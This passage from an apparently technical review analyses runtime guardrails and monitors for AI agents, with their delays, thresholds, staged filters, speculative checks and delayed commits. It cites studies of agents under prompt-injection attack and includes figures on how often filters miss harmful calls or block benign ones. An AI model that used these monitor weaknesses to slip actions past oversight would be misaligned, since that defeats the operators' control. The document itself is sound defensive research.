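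The scores that existing guardrails produce are not probabilities of harm. SafePred sends an action back if its risk score exceeds 0.7, but that score comes from a language model's list of broken policies and was never meant as a probability. If it were one, the threshold would be right only if the harm were less than half as bad as a needless stop, which is implausible for a deleted database. DreamGuard's conformal thresholds limit how many safe runs trigger an alarm, regardless of how severe the harm would be.

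An operator can still use the formula to compare calls. It implies that a guardrail should be much stricter with a call that can't be undone than with one that someone has practised undoing. But it can't give an exact threshold until someone has measured what a given score means in the operator's own traffic.

### A cheap filter before a slow judge

One way to reduce the delay without replacing a slow judge is to run a fast check on every call and send only the doubtful calls to the judge. If the fast check takes t₁ seconds, the judge takes t₂, and the share of calls sent on is s, the average delay per call is t₁ + s·t₂. With a check as fast as DreamGuard, a judge as slow as SafePred and 5% of calls sent on, the average delay would be about 0.56 seconds. A run of 50 calls would then take 28 seconds longer, compared with almost 9 minutes longer if the judge checked every call.

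*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) tested such a design on agents under attack from hostile text. A small classifier checks the sequence of calls and the source of each argument, such as the user's request or an incoming email. If the result is uncertain, a second check allows the argument only if it is on a list of known values and came from a trusted source. The remaining calls go to a language model, which compares the action with the user's request.

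The classifier decided 96.1% of the actions alone, the list allowed another 0.8%, and the judge decided the remaining 3.1%. The judge took 1.2 seconds per action on two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 processors. With about two actions per run, sending every action to the judge would have added 2.40 seconds to a run, while the staged system added 0.073 seconds. The staged system was about as accurate as the judge alone. It allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks, while the judge alone allowed 98.0% and blocked 95.4%.

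The filter did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on runs from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, without training it on either, it allowed only 64.4% of the harmless runs. In the training data, most users had named details such as the recipient in their request. In the new tasks, users often told the agent to follow instructions in a file or message, which the classifier treated as a sign of an attack. The judge might have classified some of these requests as legitimate, but calls that the classifier blocks never reach it.

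Anthropic's auto mode avoids this problem because its second stage, the judge, reviews every call that the first-stage filter blocks. But a harmful call that the filter misses still runs. If a filter flags 95% of harmful calls and the judge catches 90% of those, the two together catch 85.5%. The filter should therefore have a low threshold for flagging calls, even if the judge then has to review more of them.

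### Checking only some calls

A guardrail can also skip calls that change nothing. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on customer-facing agents, tested two versions of a guardrail in which a language model checked only calls that would change data. They added an average of 0.69 to 0.91 model calls per conversation and wrongly blocked something in 4.3% and 8.2% of benign cases. These cases are probably conversations rather than calls, because both percentages fit a total of 207 even though the two versions checked different numbers of calls.

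*TACT-Bench* also tested rules that people had coded by hand from the policy. These needed no model calls and had no false blocks, but they blocked only 3 of the 232 calls they checked. People also have to rewrite the rules for each new policy.

Joos and Pradel measured the cost and delay of selective checking in AgentBouncer, which uses a language model to judge only the critical system calls. In software-engineering tasks without an attack, the model made 7.8 decisions per task. These checks increased the cost by 38%, or about a third of a cent, and the time by 79%, from 60 to 108 seconds. AgentSentinel, a comparable system, made 63.7 model calls per task and increased both cost and time by more than 350%. Even selective checking can cause a noticeable delay, but the added cost is tiny compared with that of losing a database.

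Leaving read actions unchecked saves time, but a guardrail that doesn't check web fetches would miss the leaks that Waghmare and Sufi's session guard is designed to catch.

### Checking while the agent continues

An agent doesn't have to wait for a check to finish if it can continue in a copy of its environment. With the times from *Safety Sentry*, a step followed by its check takes 5.32 seconds. If the agent starts its next step during the check, the check finishes before that step does, so it adds no delay unless it blocks the action. A check of 10.6 seconds would end during the third step after the one being checked, so blocking the action would waste almost three steps of work.

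*AOSpec* (2026) describes a system that guesses an agent's next action and runs it early in an isolated copy of the environment, which has to behave like the real one without affecting it. The system keeps the result only if the agent then chooses that action and the real environment hasn't changed in the meantime. The time saved is at most the duration of the action or the head start, whichever is shorter, and the same limit would apply to a safety check run in parallel. *Speculative Actions* (2025) warns against running actions early when a wrong guess can't be reversed, as with deleted records or placed orders. Both papers aim to make agents faster, and neither measures how well such a safety check would work.

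*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a guardrail that avoids copying the whole system for every call. It stores only the changes an action would make, on top of a shared record of the organisation's data, then tests the result against the rules and discards the changes. The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of changes, not the amount of data. But the record has to contain the relevant facts, and an operator can't copy another company's mail server or a bank's systems.

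### Delaying the commit

When an agent uses outside services, the guardrail can let it finish its work but hold back the actions that leave the system. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently according to whether they can be reversed. A hotel reservation goes through at once, so the agent gets a real confirmation, and Atomix cancels the reservation if a later step fails. A confirmation email is held in a queue, and the agent receives only a notice that it is queued. In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 invalid ones.

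Atomix doesn't assess whether sending an email is wise, but a separate check could do so just before release. This check could be a slow judge that runs once for a whole group of actions. Atomix also depends on correct labels, since an email mislabelled as reversible would go out immediately.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole task. It makes local changes in a shadow copy, holds outgoing messages and records which earlier results each action used, so it can detect when a harmless-looking message summarises a log containing a password. The average task took 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds with it when the risky actions were approved. When they were rejected, the average was 23.64 seconds because many runs ended early.

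All 45 tasks in this test contained a risk, so the times don't show how much Cordon would slow down ordinary work. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did as well with Cordon as without it, but the paper reports only their success, not their speed. Approvals might also take much longer than in the experiment if a person has to be found and told about the problem.

A delay also changes the threshold, because u is close to 1 and R is close to zero while an email waits in the queue. A guardrail can let the agent write the email, then apply its strictest check just before the email is sent. This doesn't work if the agent needs the result to continue, for example a supplier's reply to a question it has emailed.

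The facts behind an action may change while it waits. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of an agent that plans to put a data snapshot into use after it has passed validation. Before the snapshot goes into use, somebody may update its audit record, which is harmless, or a new validation may fail. Both events change the version number, so a rule that blocks every action based on an outdated version would also block the harmless case. Rechecking whether the snapshot is valid would distinguish the two.

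Such a second check can be very fast, because it only has to confirm particular facts. In *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), saving a change to a database took 3.22 milliseconds on average, including the checks. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) reports that checking whether a page has changed since a browser agent planned its click takes less than 0.05 seconds, while one step of the agent's reasoning takes 5 to 15 seconds. But a database can't include another company's action in its own all-or-nothing commit. A payment can therefore pass the last check and still reach a bank account whose details changed a moment earlier.
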